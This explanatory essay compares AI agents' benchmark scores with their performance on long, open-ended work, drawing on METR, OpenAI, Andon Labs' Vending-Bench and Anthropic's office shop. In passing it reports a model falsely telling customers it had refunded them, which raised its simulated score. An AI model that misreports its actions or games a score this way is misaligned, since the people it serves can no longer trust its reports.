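The kind of work seems to matter more than its length. In November OpenAI reported that agents working on their own succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for systems that serve models to users. The slope between the two October rates implies that making a task about 40 times longer would lower success by as much as the drop from 79% to 25%. Length may explain some of that drop, since OpenAI doesn't say that the three kinds of task took equally long. But the order is what one would expect if work is harder when choices depend on each other. Someone monitoring a run can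 mostly follow a rule about what to do when something looks wrong, whereas new serving code has to fit a lot of existing code.

These figures are weak evidence about strategy, because OpenAI's researchers seldom delegate it. High-level planning was still a very small fraction of what the agents wrote in August. Infobae reports that the researchers who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some of them said they developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's Codex, and one said his main idea only began to work well after Codex suggested a change.

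### Short tasks that need judgement

Agents can also do worse on real work than on tests even when the work is short. In 2025, METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two open-source projects. The code passed the projects' own automatic tests 38% of the time, but METR's reviewers found that the projects could not have adopted any of it as it stood. Even the working code had faults, such as poor documentation or too few new tests, that would have taken a person 20 to 30 minutes to fix.

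In a larger comparison, published in March 2026, METR asked open-source maintainers to review AI-written fixes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench. The maintainers would have rejected about half of them, even after METR adjusted for the fact that they also reject some human work. The agents, from 2024 and 2025, couldn't revise their code after a review, as a human contributor normally would. The comparison therefore shows that their first drafts were worse than the test results suggested, not that the agents were unable to produce acceptable fixes.

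METR's November 2026 update added tasks that depend on judgement. Models had to grade philosophical arguments and design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that the models graded arguments worse than people did. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models had been clearly below it a year earlier.

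Grading an argument takes minutes and requires little or no planning. If models do badly at it, the cause can't be the number of steps or the delay before a reward, and the same weakness would hurt them in a long project.

### Six days to write a paper

In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and their colleagues describe giving agents much longer work. They got the main questions of two finished but unpublished AI papers from the researchers who wrote them, then gave agents the questions, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing and model use. The agents couldn't look up the answers because the original papers weren't online. The reviewers, who had already spent months on the same questions, rejected both of the agents' papers.

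The team spent over a hundred hours reading the logs. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them based on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. When an AI reviewer criticised their drafts, often for the same faults the human reviewers later found, the agents added caveats instead of doing new work. Both agents stopped with hours left and more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

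This is better evidence of a weakness in planning than a long run that ends in a mistake. An agent with half its budget left could have tested an abandoned idea properly, and its own reviewer had told it what was wrong. But the agents also ignored explicit limits on the paper's length, and obeying those takes no foresight. Kapoor and Narayanan's co-authors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or had committed to an early view and couldn't use feedback.

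Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew they were reading an AI's work, and may have preferred their own approach to the problem. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they are known for scepticism about explosive AI progress, and say they recruited collaborators who don't all share it. One reader pointed out that the study tested a model inside the OpenClaw harness, and that how well it budgets time or decides when work is good enough may depend as much on the harness as on the model.

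METR has compared agents and people on a single problem as the budget grows. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the amount of money at which an AI and human researchers achieve the same improvement. Below that amount, the AI achieves more than people for the same money, and above it, less. METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, and METR estimated that people now needed about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each further 1% reduction.

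Six models could each spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1% and 1.5% faster, respectively, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress. The horizons ranged from zero to about $3,300. METR considers the human cost very uncertain, but the design has an advantage over most comparisons of short and long work because the problem stays the same and only the amount of effort changes. The results also fit what the speedrun's contributors told METR, that they had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. Agents that find easy improvements quickly may still be poor at deciding which unpromising ideas are worth another week of work.

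### A shop that has to stay open

Running a vending machine takes much less insight than AI research, but it goes on for longer. In Vending-Bench, a simulation Andon Labs introduced in 2025, an agent starts with $500 and pays a small daily fee. It emails suppliers, waits for deliveries, fills the machine and sets prices. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite it as a case where the decisions are simple but the runs exceed 20 million tokens.

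In the original tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of about $2,200 in cash and stock. The one person who tried the simulation ended with $844. But every model had runs that failed because it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or got stuck repeating itself. In one run, Claude assumed goods had arrived because their delivery date had come. When it couldn't stock them, it decided the business had failed and tried to report the continuing $2 daily fee to the FBI as a crime. Andon Labs found no clear link between these failures and when the model's context window filled up.

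Checking the storeroom, a very simple task, would have prevented this failure. The trouble began with a false belief, as it did in Gemini's search for Tea in Pokémon, so the run is weak evidence about Claude's planning.

Later models kept the business going for much longer. In a harder version that covers a full year, Gemini 3 Pro turned the $500 into about $5,500 in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs thought a good strategy could earn around $63,000, so avoiding collapse was evidently only part of the problem. Opus 4.6 also told customers that it had refunded them when it hadn't. The score counts the money in the bank, so withholding refunds raised it, though doing this would soon drive away a real shop's customers.

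In 2025, Anthropic had Claude run a real shop in its office. Helen Toner recounts in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* that Claude sometimes invented the address for payments, so the money never arrived. It began selling metal cubes to employees without looking up what they cost, and lost money on them. It also told someone that it would be waiting by the shop in a navy blazer and a red tie. Claude could certainly look up a price if asked to do so as an isolated task, but it was not in the habit of doing so before making an offer. In a second phase, with newer models and better tools for tracking costs, Anthropic reported that the shop had few loss-making weeks.

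### Where failed runs first go wrong

Wang, Wen and colleagues studied 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents, most of them trying to answer research questions. They had Claude read each run in full and record the earliest error that led to the failure. Half of these errors came within the first 18% of the run. In 72% of the runs, the agents received evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

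The errors began at different stages of the work:

| Stage | Runs |
|---|---|
| Setting the task's scope and limits | 13 |
| Choosing or revising a plan | 24 |
| Carrying out an operation | 34 |
| Interpreting a result | 10 |
| Checking, recovering or finishing | 14 |

A quarter of the failures began while an agent was choosing or revising its plan, but planning played a larger part than that figure suggests, because a bad plan can also come from bad instructions or a misread result. Wang, Wen and colleagues found that restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have saved 35 runs. In another 56, the agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again.

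Some runs failed for reasons unrelated to the agents' abilities, so they should not count as failures of long-horizon planning. A text search of 58 runs by one of the systems found that in 26 of them, a content filter had stopped the coordinating agent and the harness had then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

The runs were mostly short by current standards, and Claude's readings of them are partly matters of judgement.

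### Whether the two kinds of skill rise together

Performance on long work has risen closely with performance on test tasks, which supports the view that success on one carries over to the other. METR's time horizons have grown exponentially, and OpenAI's agents have improved on tasks of four to eight hours as well as shorter ones. The best score on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects has risen steeply. Models have also improved at running a simulated shop and even at designing evaluations. If long work needed a separate ability that current training doesn't improve, these results would probably have stayed flat while scores on short tasks rose.

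In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), by contrast, Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly but describe a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A plausible reason is that reinforcement learning needs a score, and a program can score a proof or a piece of code far more easily than anyone can score a choice of research direction.

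Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that faster work on verifiable tasks would speed up a whole project by much. Suppose AI does a share $a$ of the work $s$ times faster, and the rest takes as long as before. The project then goes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-a)+a/s}$$

If AI does half the work a hundred times faster, the project goes slightly less than twice as fast. The researchers apply this reasoning, known as Amdahl's law, to AI research. It also applies to organising a conference, where the organiser can produce letters instantly but still has to wait for speakers to answer.

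Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports an estimate from METR's study of Anthropic that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, although Anthropic's researchers mostly used the models as assistants. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think that increased spending and other inputs explain much of it. If METR is right, AI that is good at delegated tasks can speed up a very long project that people direct, but this isn't evidence that the AI could direct the project itself.

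The claim that the gap is "growing" is harder to defend than the claim that it is a "chasm", because showing growth requires measuring both kinds of work on a common scale, and nobody has one. Without one, we can't tell whether a model that went from clearly below METR's bar to slightly above it in a year improved more or less than a model whose horizon grew eightfold.

Test results are a much better guide to which of two models will do better at long work than to whether either can do a particular job. METR found that models' time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight than for software, partly because the models perceived the screen badly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of hours in software but only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world, and nobody could have predicted the second figure from the first. A newer model will still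 probably beat an older one at all of these tasks.

The way developers build benchmarks may also widen the gap. METR says it mostly makes tasks that models can't yet do but may manage within a year or two. Progress on such tasks should be faster than on a random sample of someone's work, which also includes tasks that models can already do and tasks that will stay out of reach for longer.

### What changes along with length

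Longer work also tends to be vaguer, to give results later, and to depend more on other people and on things nobody wrote down. To find out which of these makes an agent do worse on a month's work than on a one-hour test, a study would have to vary length and each of these factors separately.

Scheduling the talks at the society's conference would make a good task for this, because experimenters can write many versions of it and compare the results:

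| What changes | Standard version | Changed version |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | The brief lists what makes a good schedule | The brief asks for a good schedule, and the judges use the same list |
| Feedback | A program reports clashes at once | The report arrives after a simulated month of further decisions |
| Other people | The brief says when each speaker is free | The agent has to ask simulated speakers, and some change their minds |
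| Hidden context | The brief describes last year's mistakes | The agent has to find them in old emails |
| Length | 20 talks | 200 talks |

The experimenters could write 160 different briefs and, for each one, toss a coin for every row to decide which version to use. Each side of every comparison would then have about 80 briefs, giving roughly an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success from 80% to 60%. Running the same agent repeatedly on a few briefs would be much less informative, because its attempts at one task often all succeed or all fail. Experienced organisers would also have to do the tasks, because a vague brief may be as hard for them as for the agent.

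If slips simply accumulate, scheduling 200 talks should be harder than scheduling 20, even when everything else stays in its standard version. If Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are right, vagueness and late feedback should hurt performance more than the number of talks does. The causes may also combine. An agent that learns of a clash a month late can easily repair a schedule of 20 talks, but with 200 it may have built most of the programme around the mistake.
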